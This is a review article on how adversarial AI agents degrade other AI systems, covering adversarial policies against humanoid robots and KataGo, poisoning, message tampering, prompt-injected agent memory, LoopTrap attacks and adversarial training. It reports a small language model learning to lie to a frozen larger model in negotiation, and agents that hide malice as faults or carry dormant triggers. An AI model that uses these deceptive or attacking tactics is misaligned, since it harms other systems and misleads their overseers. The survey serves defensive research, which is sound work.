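# How malicious AI agents degrade other AI systems, and how to defend against them

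## What it means for one AI system to degrade another

An AI system can make another AI system in the same environment perform worse or stop working, often without touching the other system's code. For example, a trading program can fill a market with orders that mislead a rival program, a robot can park in another robot's path, and a language model in a team can argue for a wrong answer until the others adopt it. Researchers in machine learning, computer security and distributed computing have all worked on this problem, mostly under different names.

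### Agents, policies and the places they share

*From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as an entity that can perceive its environment, make decisions and take actions. An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does based on what it observes. In most of the systems discussed here, the policy is a trained neural network. A common training method is reinforcement learning, in which the agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time. For example, a warehouse robot might gain one point per parcel delivered and lose a fraction of a point for every second of travel. This reward includes nothing for giving way to other robots in a narrow aisle. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earned reward around the robots present at the time, so a robot that drives unlike any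 of those can create situations the policy has never had to handle.

*Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent as a large language model combined with components for pursuing a goal, keeping a memory, planning, and acting through external tools. The agent runs in a loop, reading the current state, choosing a step, taking it, and reading the result before choosing again. A false statement that enters the loop once can therefore be stored in memory and affect decisions much later.

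A shared environment is any world, network, market or computer in which the actions of one system change what another observes or can do. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) defines a multi-agent system as two or more autonomous agents that interact through direct communication or by modifying an environment they share. Under this definition, two agents that never exchange a message still interact if they use the same corridor, order book or processor.

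From here on, the adversary is the AI system that degrades another, either because its operator built it to or because its own goal leads it to do so. The victim is the system whose performance drops.

### Measuring the damage

Degradation is the victim's performance among ordinary agents minus its performance with the adversary present. With J for the average score over many runs:

$$D = J_{\text{ordinary}} - J_{\text{adversary}}$$

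Take an invented warehouse robot that makes 95 deliveries an hour with its usual partners. When a robot that moves at random joins them, the figure falls to 80. When an adversary takes that extra place instead, a robot whose training rewarded it for getting in the way, the figure falls to 60. The degradation is 35 deliveries an hour. But 15 of those would have gone to any newcomer with no idea where it was driving, and only 20 are due to the attack:

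$$35 = (95 - 80) + (80 - 60)$$

The split matters for repairs because a victim that loses 15 deliveries to a clumsy stranger needs more practice among strangers, which may do little about the other 20. A tester who reports only the fall from 95 to 60 could have found a clever attack or just a brittle robot, and the reader can't tell which.

The figure of 20 depends on the choice of a random robot as the comparison. A robot with a dead battery in the busiest aisle might reduce deliveries by more than 15 without any intelligence. Even a well-driven extra robot reduces deliveries somewhat because it takes up floor space, so a careful tester would run that case too. Hourly figures also vary, so each of the three numbers has to be averaged over enough hours to distinguish a gap of 20 from noise.

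In *SoK*, a survey of 57 papers on attacks against already trained agents, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023) found that studies of tampering with a victim's actions commonly reported reward or win rate. They argue for measuring regret instead, which is how much worse the agent's action was than the best one available, judged in hindsight. Regret at the moment of the attack measures the damage done by the forced move, while regret over the following steps measures how badly the victim handles the resulting situation. For example, a robot forced into the wrong aisle may lose ten seconds to the forced move and then, because of a weakness in its own policy, two minutes finding its way out.

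Studies of language-model agents more often report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack achieves its stated aim. This rate doesn't measure degradation, since an attack that nearly always works may do very little damage each time. Success rates from different tests are also hard to compare. Baek and colleagues compare three tests. The first counts a success when the agent uses its tools to carry out the attacker's task, the second counts one when a multiple-choice answer shifts in the prescribed way, and the third counts recovered personal data. They advise keeping these measures separate.

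### Four routes of harm

The least intrusive way to degrade another AI system is to influence it through behaviour it observes. The adversary takes only actions that the environment allows any agent to take, such as driving, bidding, or moving pieces. Standen and colleagues call this the most feasible attack, because it requires only the ability to act, but also the most difficult and the least effective. That last judgment seems at odds with their account of adversarial policies, which are trained to make one particular victim fail by legal moves. They describe these policies as highly effective in the video game StarCraft II.

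An adversary can also intercept and alter the messages agents send each other, or send false ones, such as "aisle four is closed". Standen, Kim and Szabo expect altered messages to be harder to defend against, because they arrive under a trusted sender's name. They add that people may not be able to read the messages of agents that learn their own signalling code, so an interceptor could replace a message entirely without any human noticing. Their survey found only two papers on altered messages and two on invented ones. *Finding the Weakest Link*, a later paper by the same researchers, uses the victim network's gradients (how strongly its output responds to a small change in each input) to identify the agent, message and moment most susceptible to attack, so an attacker need not corrupt every message.

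Poisoning corrupts what a victim learns from. *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks For Multiple Agent Systems* (2023) lists five kinds of attack on reinforcement learning: attacks on observations, the environment, actions, or rewards, and mixtures of these. Most of them require some access to the victim's signals. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reviews a case that is more revealing about how one AI system can attack another, in which the attacker controls one of the learners. This attacker only needs to take part in the training, because the other learners learn from playing against it. A victim that keeps training after deployment remains at risk.

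The remaining route is to take resources the victim needs or to tamper with the victim directly. Baek and colleagues list the resources an attacker can use up: computation, memory, the model's context window, quotas for calling outside services, and the capacity of those services. The victim's policy is intact but lacks the resources to run, as when a robot finds every charging dock occupied. Direct tampering means changing the readings that reach the victim's policy or the commands that leave it. It usually requires a break-in or physical access to a sensor, which makes it the closest of the four to ordinary hacking.

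A single attack can involve several of these. In an example from Baek and colleagues, a malicious document misleads an agent's reasoning, persists in its memory, and eventually triggers an unauthorised action. A defender who records only where the damage appeared will miss how the attack entered the system.

Published taxonomies classify these threats differently. Standen and colleagues list five attack vectors: altered actions, altered observations, altered messages, malicious messages and ordinary behaviour. These apply only to policies that are already trained, so they exclude poisoning. Zhang and colleagues group threats by the agent's degree of autonomy, separating threats to its reasoning, threats that arise once it uses tools, and threats that appear only when many agents form a society. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) treats risks from coordination, shared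 state, delegated authority and distributed tool access as distinct, while other lists include them under known attacks on single agents. Schroeder de Witt lists eleven threats, including secret collusion, swarm attacks and the monopolising of resources, and describes the list as incomplete.

The most detailed classification, by Baek and colleagues, has 32 families of threat. Each family carries four labels: the part of the system affected, the boundary where the attack enters or spreads, the security property it violates, and the kind of system in which someone has tested it. A defender should look at the testing label first. Of the 22 studies with public code or data that Baek and colleagues examined, 16 attacked single agents and six attacked groups, though they caution that this count describes their selection and not the whole field. Even so, a long list of multi-agent threats doesn't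 mean that many of them have been tested on groups of agents.

### Malicious, faulty, or at cross purposes

A malicious agent lowers the victim's performance on purpose, as its task or as a means to some other goal. A faulty agent has a broken sensor or a bug, and would do its job properly if it could. An agent with conflicting instructions works exactly as its owner intended, but its owner told it to clear the loading bay by six and the victim's route runs through the loading bay. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* has names for some of the non-malicious cases: miscoordination, when agents with shared goals fail to cooperate, and conflict, when differing goals are the reason. (Its remaining category, collusion, is cooperation that nobody else wants.)

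The line between conflict and malice is blurry. Standen and colleagues include among the attacks they describe an experiment by Blumenkamp and colleagues, in which an agent that could send messages to a cooperating team learned to maximise its own reward and harmed the team as a side effect. Such an agent becomes a full adversary once harming the team increases its reward, and training can lead to this without anyone intending it. Schroeder de Witt makes a similar point with OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, where a simple competitive reward led agents to exploit the ramps and boxes in their simulated world in ways nobody had foreseen.

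The remedy depends on whether an agent is faulty, working under conflicting instructions, or malicious. An engineer can repair a fault, and two owners can renegotiate clashing instructions, but neither remedy works for long against malice. The pattern of errors also differs. Three robots with independently bad sensors will seldom report the same wrong shelf, so a majority vote corrects them, while three robots under one attacker's control can agree on the wrong shelf every time. Baek and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that an adversarial participant, unlike independent error, can exploit the coordination mechanism itself.

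However, the defender usually has only a log of behaviour, and the same log fits all three explanations. A robot that blocks an aisle for forty seconds looks the same whether its battery sagged, its owner sent it there, or its training rewarded the blocking. A competent adversary has good reason to make its behaviour look like a fault. It can also behave well towards the supervisor and badly towards one colleague, or carry a hidden trigger that stays dormant through every inspection. Repeated incidents help somewhat. If the victim takes a new route and the robot blocks that one too, a weak battery is no longer a good explanation. But an agent with conflicting instructions may also re-plan, so this does not prove malice. Schroeder de Witt notes that suspicion can also do harm, because a team whose members treat one another as possible traitors may stop cooperating at all.

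### Writing down the attacker

Even when an attacker's motives are hard to establish, a defender can still state what the system has to withstand. A claim that a system is robust is meaningful only if it specifies the attacker, and a usable description of the attacker covers six things besides the route of attack.

Attacks differ in what the attacker knows. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses three grades. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge, perhaps only the ability to submit queries and see answers. A gray-box attacker falls in between, for instance knowing the architecture but not the trained parameters. These grades are rather coarse for a group of language-model agents. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) instead specifies whether the attacker sees the other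 agents' responses, whether it knows the rule that combines them, and whether it knows which model the managing agent runs on. The paper then removes each kind of knowledge and adapts the attack. For example, an attacker that cannot see the others' responses collects agents of its own, with varied prompts and models, and optimises its lie against their answers.

Secrecy may therefore protect a system less than its owner hopes. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports this. Attacks that add small disturbances to agents' observations generally rely on a stand-in copy of the victim's policy, which the attacker builds from recorded pairs of observations and actions. The paper's own attack, Misalign, needs less information but matched or beat imitation-based attacks in several tasks.

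The description should also give the number of agents the attacker controls, which the literature writes as f of n, and state whether those agents can coordinate. The discussion of redundancy covers how large f can grow before a group can no longer outvote its hostile members.

An AI system can be attacked during training or after deployment. Some attacks require access at both stages. For example, according to NIST, a backdoor attacker must control training data to plant the trigger and later inputs to set it off.

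The budget limits the attacker's money, queries, time or the size of the disturbance it can cause. *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks* models agents that attack other agents, each with its own budget and a separate cost for every pair of attacker and target, so the attacker has to decide which agents to attack and when. The description should also include the attacker's aim, because it determines what to measure. Deliveries per hour will reveal an attack meant to reduce deliveries, but may not change if the attacker wants a particular pallet sent to the wrong dock.

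Finally, attackers differ in whether they adapt, meaning that someone retrains or redesigns them against the defence actually in place. *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) is unusually clear that it excludes attacks that learn to get past a known judge. Its attacker can inject content into inputs, poison the shared knowledge base and publish malicious plugins, but it knows nothing about the model that judges the agents' actions. This is a legitimate choice, but it means the results hold for attackers that do not adapt. NIST observes that the field has a history of publishing defences that were tested against weak attacks and later broken by stronger ones.

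Some researchers avoid most of this list by assuming the worst. A Byzantine agent, a term from distributed computing, may behave in any way, including telling the truth to one agent and lying to another. Nobody has to guess how it will behave, and a guarantee that holds against any f Byzantine agents also holds against f clumsy, faulty or greedy ones. But the assumption still fixes the number of hostile agents, and it can be too pessimistic to be useful. For example, a Byzantine robot can block a warehouse's only doorway. Deliveries then fall to zero whatever the victim's policy, so the operator learns nothing about the policy.

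A narrower assumption, such as that a robot has to keep moving, gives a useful number. But that number stops being valid, without warning, if an attacker breaks the assumption. It seems sensible to assume the worst where software combines reports and can collect more than it needs, and to assume narrower limits where physical rules or access controls enforce them.

For the warehouse, a complete description could look like this:

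| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Route | Movement on the floor only; no messages, no access to other robots' software, no use of the charging docks |
| Knowledge | Gray-box: the floor map, the traffic rules and a week of watching the victim, but not the parameters of its policy |
| Number | f = 1 of n = 10 robots, with no accomplices |
| Timing | Deployment; the victim does not learn on the job |
| Budget | One body with the same top speed as the others; no collisions; at most ten seconds at a standstill in any aisle; one eight-hour shift a day |
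| Aim | As few deliveries per hour by the victim as possible |
| Adaptation | Yes; its operator retrains it overnight against any change in the victim |

The victim makes 60 deliveries an hour against this attacker, but that figure may not hold against a different one. Suppose the warehouse starts retraining the victim every weekend on the week's driving logs. The hostile robot is the same machine with the same budget, but the timing entry must now include training, because its driving on Tuesday can teach the victim a bad habit for the following week.

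## Testing a finished system against an opponent trained to beat it

A victim that does not learn after deployment is easier to test than one that does, because its policy stays the same. A tester can train an opponent against it for as long as the budget allows and then measure how badly the victim does. The trained opponent's policy is called an adversarial policy, and it may be good at nothing except beating this one victim.

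### Turning a two-player game into a one-player problem

The starting point is a two-player Markov game, a mathematical description of two agents acting in a world that changes step by step. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, the work that introduced this form of attack, write the game as

$$M = (S, (A_\alpha, A_\nu), T, (R_\alpha, R_\nu))$$

where α marks the adversary and ν the victim. S is the set of states the world can be in, and each A is the set of actions open to one player. T gives the probability of each next state once both have acted, and each R is a player's reward.

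The tester then freezes the victim, which means that its policy π_ν no longer changes. In any state s, the victim now picks its action with fixed probabilities, so the tester can fold those probabilities into the rules of the world. For a victim with a finite list of actions:

$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$$

The same substitution turns the adversary's reward into R′_α, which no longer treats the victim's action as another player's choice. What remains is a Markov decision process, the ordinary one-player problem that reinforcement learning solves:

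$$M_\alpha = (S, A_\alpha, T_\alpha, R'_\alpha)$$

Suppose the warehouse victim turns left at a certain junction 70% of the time and right 30% of the time. If the adversary parks in the left aisle, it blocks the victim with probability 0.7. Because the victim has stopped learning, the adversary can treat that probability as a fixed property of the environment, like the friction of the floor. If the victim were still learning, the probability would fall as it came to avoid the left aisle, and the adversary would have to keep adapting.

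The adversary's task is to find the policy π_α with the highest expected total of discounted rewards:

$$\max_{\pi_\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R'_\alpha\big(s^{(t)}, a_\alpha^{(t)}, s^{(t+1)}\big)\right]$$

The discount γ, a number below 1, makes early rewards count for slightly more than late ones. The tester may know the rules of the game perfectly but not T_α, because the victim's probabilities are hidden inside its network. So the adversary has to learn by trial and error.

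It is realistic to assume that the victim is frozen for many deployed systems. Gleave and colleagues point out that operators of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults. Freezing the model also gives an attacker a target that doesn't change.

### An opponent that wins lying on the ground

The first victims were simulated robots that other researchers had trained for two-player contests. In You Shall Not Pass, one humanoid tries to run past another to a finish line, and the blocker wins if the runner does not reach it. The other contests were a penalty shootout and sumo wrestling. Each robot observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, plus the positions of its opponent's joints. The victims had trained by self-play against random earlier versions of their opponents for 680 million to 1,360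 million time steps, and they could beat a range of opponents.

Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the victims. The adversary received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw, with no separate reward for confusing the victim. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

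In the game You Shall Not Pass, the resulting adversary falls to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up. The runner falls over too, although nobody has touched it. The adversary wins 86% of games, while a normal opponent that runs and blocks wins 47%.

To check whether any unfamiliar behaviour would have beaten the victims, the researchers also ran them against an opponent that moved at random and one that did not move at all. These opponents serve the same purpose as the clumsy newcomer in the warehouse example. In You Shall Not Pass and in sumo, both won less than 1% of games, so unfamiliarity explains none of the 39-point drop in the runner's win rate, from 53% against a normal opponent to 14% against the adversary. The result is less clear in the penalty shootout, where the random and motionless opponents won as often as 30% to 50% of the time. Part of an adversary's success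 in that game may therefore come from the victim's brittleness to any unfamiliar behaviour.

The attack also had limits. A sumo wrestler loses as soon as it falls, so the adversary could not win by lying down and learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did.

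### Hiding the adversary from the victim

Even in You Shall Not Pass, the adversary might have been physically getting in the way. Gleave and colleagues tested this by masking the victim. They kept the runner's policy the same but replaced its readings of the opponent's position with a fixed value typical of the start of a game, so the runner behaved as if its opponent were still at the starting point.

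| Opponent | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The masked runner, which can't see the adversary lying on the floor, beats it 99% of the time. The adversary's body, its movements and the physics are the same with and without masking, so the damage must come from what the runner sees. The test does not show which feature of the contorted pose causes the harm. Masking is not a good defence either, because a masked runner loses to an ordinary blocker far more often than a runner that can see its opponent.

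The pattern was similar in the other contests. A trained network can do worse with more information, whereas an ideal reasoner could ignore whatever didn't help. The network's responses are reliable for inputs like those it met in training, and the adversary's poses are unlike them. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the activity inside the victims' networks during games against normal opponents. Activity during games against the adversary was the least likely under that model. Activity against the random opponent was only slightly more likely, yet that opponent almost never won in two of the three humanoid contests. This suggests that the adversary won by finding particular unfamiliar inputs that make the victim's actions go badly wrong, since unfamiliarity alone was not enough.

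If an adversary does its damage through what the victim observes, a victim that observes more about its opponent should be easier to attack. Gleave and colleagues compared two versions of sumo. The victim's observation includes 24 numbers for the opponent's joints when the players are humanoids, and 15 when they are four-legged "ants". The adversary did much worse against the ants. This is weak support for the hypothesis, because the bodies also differ, and a four-legged robot is presumably harder to topple whatever it observes.

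### Beating a Go program that no human can beat

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) studies attacks on KataGo, which was the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The simulated robots may have lost because they were not experts at their sports, and because a small error in a balancing robot's joints is enough to make it fall. KataGo was a much stronger player, and a move in Go is a discrete choice that a tiny error does not spoil. KataGo has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and it can search ahead through possible continuations before each move. The amount of search is counted in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already superhuman somewhat above 128 visits per move.

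KataGo learned through self-play. The researchers instead trained the adversary through what they call victim-play, in which it plays against a frozen KataGo and learns only from its own turns. Learning from KataGo's turns as well would have taught the adversary to imitate KataGo.

The adversary's look-ahead search also had to change. A program trained by self-play searches as if its opponent would choose moves the way it does, which would make the adversary plan for the wrong opponent. So whenever the adversary's search reaches a position where it is KataGo's turn, it runs KataGo's own network and samples a move from its output. This requires gray-box access, here meaning that the attacker can run the victim's network on any position but cannot see its weights. The faster version of the search ignores KataGo's own look-ahead. A more accurate version runs a full KataGo search at each of these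 positions, which takes much more compute.

An adversary that starts from random weights loses almost every game against a superhuman program, which leaves it little to learn from. The researchers therefore trained it first against an early, weak snapshot of KataGo, whose training history is public, and switched to a stronger one each time the adversary won more than half its games. Once the adversary had caught up with the latest network, they let KataGo search more, in steps.

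The first adversary exploited the rules by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass while the adversary was ahead on points. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game. It won 99.9% of the time after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The first adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games, and the researchers looked for a new attack.

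The second adversary found a more interesting weakness. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a grid. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary first sets up a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a closed ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside and fills the remaining empty points one by one. A competent human would see the danger and either break out or capture some of the surrounding stones. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the entire ring.

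The adversary used this cyclic attack to win 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per move, which would take KataGo over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

The adversary is a weak Go player overall. It played more than 2,300 games on a public Go server and ranked as a novice, and a member of the research team who is a Go novice also beat it. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and beginners beat the adversary. Wang and colleagues treat this kind of circle as a sign of a real exploit, and it serves much the same purpose as the masking test for the robots. They also tried simple scripted attacks, such as playing random moves around the edge of the board. The best of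 these won 45% of games against KataGo without search when KataGo played black, but none worked well once KataGo had as few as four visits.

The researchers next ran the adversary, without further training, against two other strong programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program. People did far better with the same idea. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 against a KataGo-based bot on a public server, with no computer assistance. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, and he beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other players have since repeated the attack on more programs. The adversary probably transferred less well than the human players did because its look-ahead kept predicting KataGo's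 moves, while a person can adjust to a new opponent. Even if an operator keeps a model private, an attacker can develop the attack on a similar public model and carry over the idea.

### Rewards written by a language model, and other newer attacks

The later methods keep the frozen victim and mostly change what the attacker is rewarded for. A beginner learns little from a reward for winning, because it loses nearly every game and a near miss scores the same as a hopeless attempt. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, GPT-4o, to write the reward instead. Given a description of the task, GPT-4o writes four candidate reward functions, and each is used to train an attacker for a short time. GPT-4o then reads the training records, picks the most effective candidate, and bases the next four on it. Four rounds and 32 calls to the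 model were enough. The final reward for the sumo task rewards the attacker for staying upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing the victim, and shifts its weight from stability to aggression as the attacker starts to win.

The language model designs the objective here, while ordinary reinforcement learning still finds the moves. A second component looks for critical states, the moments at which replacing the victim's action with a random one would cost it most. The attacker earns extra reward around those moments for causing small changes in what the victim observes that lead to large changes in what it does. The resulting success rates, next to those of the original method as Jiang and colleagues reran it, were:

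| Task | Reward for winning only (Gleave and colleagues' method) | Reward by language model, plus critical states |
|---|---|---|
| Sumo, humanoids | 37% | 65% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 85% |
| Penalty shootout | 68% | 91% |
| Highway, merging | 33% | 60% |
| Highway, exit | 28% | 55% |
| Highway, cut-in | 27% | 54% |

The gains are consistent, but the middle column needs some caution. In You Shall Not Pass, the original method reaches 51% in this table, whereas Gleave and colleagues reported 86% with it, using the best of five training runs. The new method does not improve on that 86%. The table also omits the failure rate without an attack. In a separate test by Jiang and colleagues, the merging car failed in 43% of episodes when nobody tampered with its actions, so some of the 60% may be ordinary failure.

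An adversary can make a victim fail without taking part in its task. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystanders that belong to neither side of a contest, such as another car on the road. A bystander usually can't see the victim's reward, so it can't learn to minimise it directly. The researchers instead rewarded it for two visible signs of failure, damage to the victim and delay to its task, and trained a second network to estimate this reward from the bystander's partial view. The bystanders cut the victims' win rate by between 87% and 96% on four StarCraft II maps, by 80% in highway driving and by 40% at an intersection. Peng and colleagues give the example of a business that might use such an attack to make a rival brand's self-driving cars crash.

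An attacker's success is harder to interpret in driving than in Go. Gleave and colleagues studied only games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, because in a shared activity like driving even the best possible policy may be exploitable. A car that brakes for obstacles will be late if another car keeps getting in its way. Some of the damage in these experiments may therefore be unavoidable, and a tester would want to know how a careful human driver fares against the same bystander.

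The same method works on language models. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) built a negotiation game in which two players divide ten coins. Each player holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values a coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. Each sends one message, and then both state how many coins they want. If they are honest and the player with the winning hand takes all the coins, the pair earns 100 points in a round. If both demand all ten, the game splits the coins evenly and the pair earns 55.

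The researchers froze GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model from 2025, and trained a much smaller model with 7 billion parameters to earn as much as possible against it. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one, and its earnings rose while the victim's fell. Although nobody had rewarded it for lying, the small model learned to claim falsely that scissors beat rock, so that it must value the coins more and its partner should ask for fewer. The large model went along with this. GPT-5 nano, another frozen victim, lost out in a similar way, although this result comes from a single training run. Both victims ran with low reasoning effort, and it is unclear how well such a crude lie would work on a model that reasoned for longer.

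Text attacks may not need reinforcement learning to be tailored to their victim. *LoopTrap* (2026) attacks the way language-model agents decide that a task is finished. Three methods that ignored the target's behaviour succeeded in 56.6% to 62.4% of attempts across eight agents. Profiling each agent first raised the success rate substantially, especially for agents with a few marked weaknesses. GPT-4o was mostly vulnerable to prompts that kept extending the task, while Gemini 3 Pro more often gave way to claims of authority. A tester who runs the same list of attack prompts on every agent would miss many of these agent-specific weaknesses.

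### What the tester needs

None of these searches requires the victim's weights. They need at least a frozen copy of the victim that the tester can run as often as needed, an environment to run it in, and a score that measures the adversary's progress. In the humanoid experiments, the adversary had access only to the victim's behaviour. The Go experiments also required queries to the victim's network. Training the Go adversary took the equivalent of about 2,200 days on a single data-centre graphics processor, compared with eight hours on four ordinary processor cores for a humanoid adversary.

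Outside simulation, the obstacle is usually the number of trials needed. A real warehouse robot making one decision per second would take about 230 days to complete 20 million steps. A tester who lacks a simulator or a runnable copy of the system can train an imitation of it from recordings, as *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) does. But this can also take a lot of data. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work that needed tens of millions of steps to imitate simulated robots, and they expect imitating a Go-playing system to take more. The imitation may also lack the flaw the tester is looking for, since it is most accurate in situations the recordings cover.

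A tester working for the system's owner can have all of this access and should use it, even if the expected attacker has less. The Go researchers found the cyclic attack by querying KataGo's network millions of times, but a person could then carry it out with no access at all.

### What a failed search leaves open

Write J_α for the adversary's average score against the frozen victim, and π̂_α for the adversary that the search found. Then

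$$J_\alpha(\hat\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu) \;\le\; \max_{\pi_\alpha} J_\alpha(\pi_\alpha, \pi_\nu)$$

The right-hand side is the score the worst possible opponent would achieve, which is what the tester wants to know. Subtracting the score an attacker could get even against perfect play gives the victim's exploitability. Nobody can compute the right-hand side for a game like Go, which has about 10^172 possible states. A search supplies only the left-hand side. If the adversary wins often, the tester has proof of a weakness, but if it loses, the true worst case could still be anywhere above that result.

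The Go experiments show that a failed attack can make a system look safer than it is. The first adversary, which provoked early passes, could not beat KataGo at 32 visits or more. A tester who had stopped there might have concluded that a little search makes KataGo safe, but the cyclic adversary later won 97% of its games at 4,096 visits. Years of public use had not exposed the cyclic weakness either. In another training run, the researchers started the adversary from an early KataGo snapshot instead of random weights, and it found another flaw, in the hand-written rule about passing. It steered the game into positions where the only good move was to pass, which the rule forbade.

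The poor sumo results of 2019 may be a similar case. Jiang and colleagues raised the attacker's success rate in that contest from 37% to 65% by changing its reward, which suggests that some of the earlier attacks failed because of how the search was done, not because the victims were robust.

Piche and colleagues report a more persuasive case of an attack failing. They trained a negotiator with a method designed to reward cooperation and punish greed, froze it, and ran the same search that had beaten GPT-OSS-120B. Averaged over eight runs, the new opponent learned to cooperate, because cheating gave it no advantage. The result is more persuasive because the search had already succeeded against another victim in the same game, which rules out a search too weak to find anything. But the eight runs all used one algorithm, so they test only one kind of attack, and the researchers describe their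 evidence as empirical, not as a worst-case guarantee.

A report of a failed search is therefore much more useful if it states what access the tester had, the training budget, the number of separate runs and the starting points, and if the tester has shown that the same search can find a known flaw in a weaker version of the system. The result applies only to the version tested, because different versions of a program can have different weaknesses. As the first Go adversary specialised in the latest KataGo network, its win rate against an older snapshot fell from more than 90% to about 22%. An operator who updates the system being tested has to run the search again.

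## Retraining the system against its attacker

Adversarial training means training the victim on attacks so that it learns to withstand them. It is the obvious repair once a search has found an adversary that exposes a flaw, because the tester can then generate as many training games against that adversary as needed. Developers of cooperating AI teams use a version of it with simulated traitors.

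Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner in You Shall Not Pass, the humanoid that fell over when its opponent lay on the floor. They trained one copy against the adversary only, and a second against either the adversary or an ordinary blocker, picked at random at the start of each game. The adversary's win rate dropped from 87% to around 10% against both copies.

The first copy lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. The second did better, but the blocker still beat it in 57% of games, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the original runner may have relied on features that help in normal games but that an adversary can easily manipulate, in which case unlearning them would worsen performance in normal games.

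They then froze both retrained runners and ran the attack again. The new adversaries won at least as often as the old one had, but they did so by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first adversary had never touched it. The researchers took this as a sign that retraining does protect against attacks that work by confusion. They may be right, but the retrained runner still loses most of its games, and one round of retraining is too little to tell whether more rounds would eventually stop new attacks from working.

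Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put much more effort into the same question. They chose Go because it should be an easy case. The programs play far better than people, the adversary can only make legal moves, and one side's gain is the other's loss, so robustness need not conflict with ordinary skill. They also knew to defend first against the cyclic attack, which Wang and colleagues had found by training an opponent against a frozen KataGo. A novice can learn to counter it from a short explanation. The team tested three defences, attacking each with the same training method and gray-box access as before.

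### Adding the attack to KataGo's training

KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already built the first defence. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found more variants. Tseng and colleagues call this positional adversarial training. After it, the original adversary no longer won any games.

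The researchers then fine-tuned that adversary against the defended network, which raised the adversary's win rate from 0% back up to 92%. This took 8% of the compute used for the defence, and the new attack was only a slight variant of the old one. The win rate depends heavily on how much KataGo searches. Against the network of December 2023, one fine-tuned adversary won 65% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move and 27% at 65,536. Both search settings are far above the 64 visits at which that network is already superhuman.

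Another adversary found a new attack. To encourage it to explore, the researchers started it from an early snapshot of the original adversary, saved before the cyclic attack had been discovered. It learned to make KataGo give away two stones. KataGo would normally capture one stone in return, but the adversary arranges the board so that this recapture would repeat an earlier position, which Go's "superko" rule forbids. A group of the adversary's stones that looked dead then comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves illegal under the superko rule, and the gift would gain it nothing even without the rule. This "gift attack" won 91% of games at 512 visits, but its success fell sharply with more search.

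In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic adversary's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3% at 4,096 visits, and the gift adversary's from 91% to 0% at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned an older cyclic adversary against the May network. After the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 graphics processor, the adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The main change in its attack was a bigger ring of stones.

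A person could use this attack too. The team's expert player studied the games and beat the December network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt, without computer help. The previous cyclic attack had taken him more than 20 attempts at only 512 visits. Wu's first year of added positions may therefore have made the attack harder for people to copy, until a simpler variant appeared.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

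Since KataGo could learn to stop any one attack, the researchers next tried to train it against one attack after another until none were left. In each of nine rounds, they fine-tuned KataGo against the latest adversary, then the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the frozen adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.

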